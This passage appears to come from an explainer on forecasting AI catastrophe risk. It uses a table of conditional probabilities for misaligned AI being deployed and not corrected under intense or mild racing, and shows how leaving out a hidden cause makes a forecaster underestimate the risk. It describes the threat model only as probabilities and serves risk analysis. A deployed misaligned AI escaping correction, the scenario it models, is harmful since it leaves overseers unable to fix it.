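| | Alignment fails | Deployed anyway | Correction missed | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing is intense | 56% | 66% | 36% | 13.3% |
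| Racing is mild | 36% | 36% | 36% | 4.7% |

Her total is 9.0 percent, and the correct figure is 14.4 percent. Multiplying the overall rates with no drivers gave 8.4 percent, so she has captured only about a tenth of the dependence. If she had forgotten racing and included V, she would have got 13.9 percent.

She can protect herself by making each step conditional on the earlier steps as well as on racing. With intense racing, the chance of deployment given that alignment has failed is 73 percent, not 66, and the chance of a missed correction given both is 48 percent, not 36. With these figures and the matching ones for mild racing, her total would be 14.4 percent even though her network doesn't include V. But she would have to estimate the effect of a cause she hasn't thought of.

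She might notice that her network is missing something if she also estimates the overall risk directly and gets a higher figure, as Kokotajlo did with the six premises. But such a gap can have other causes.
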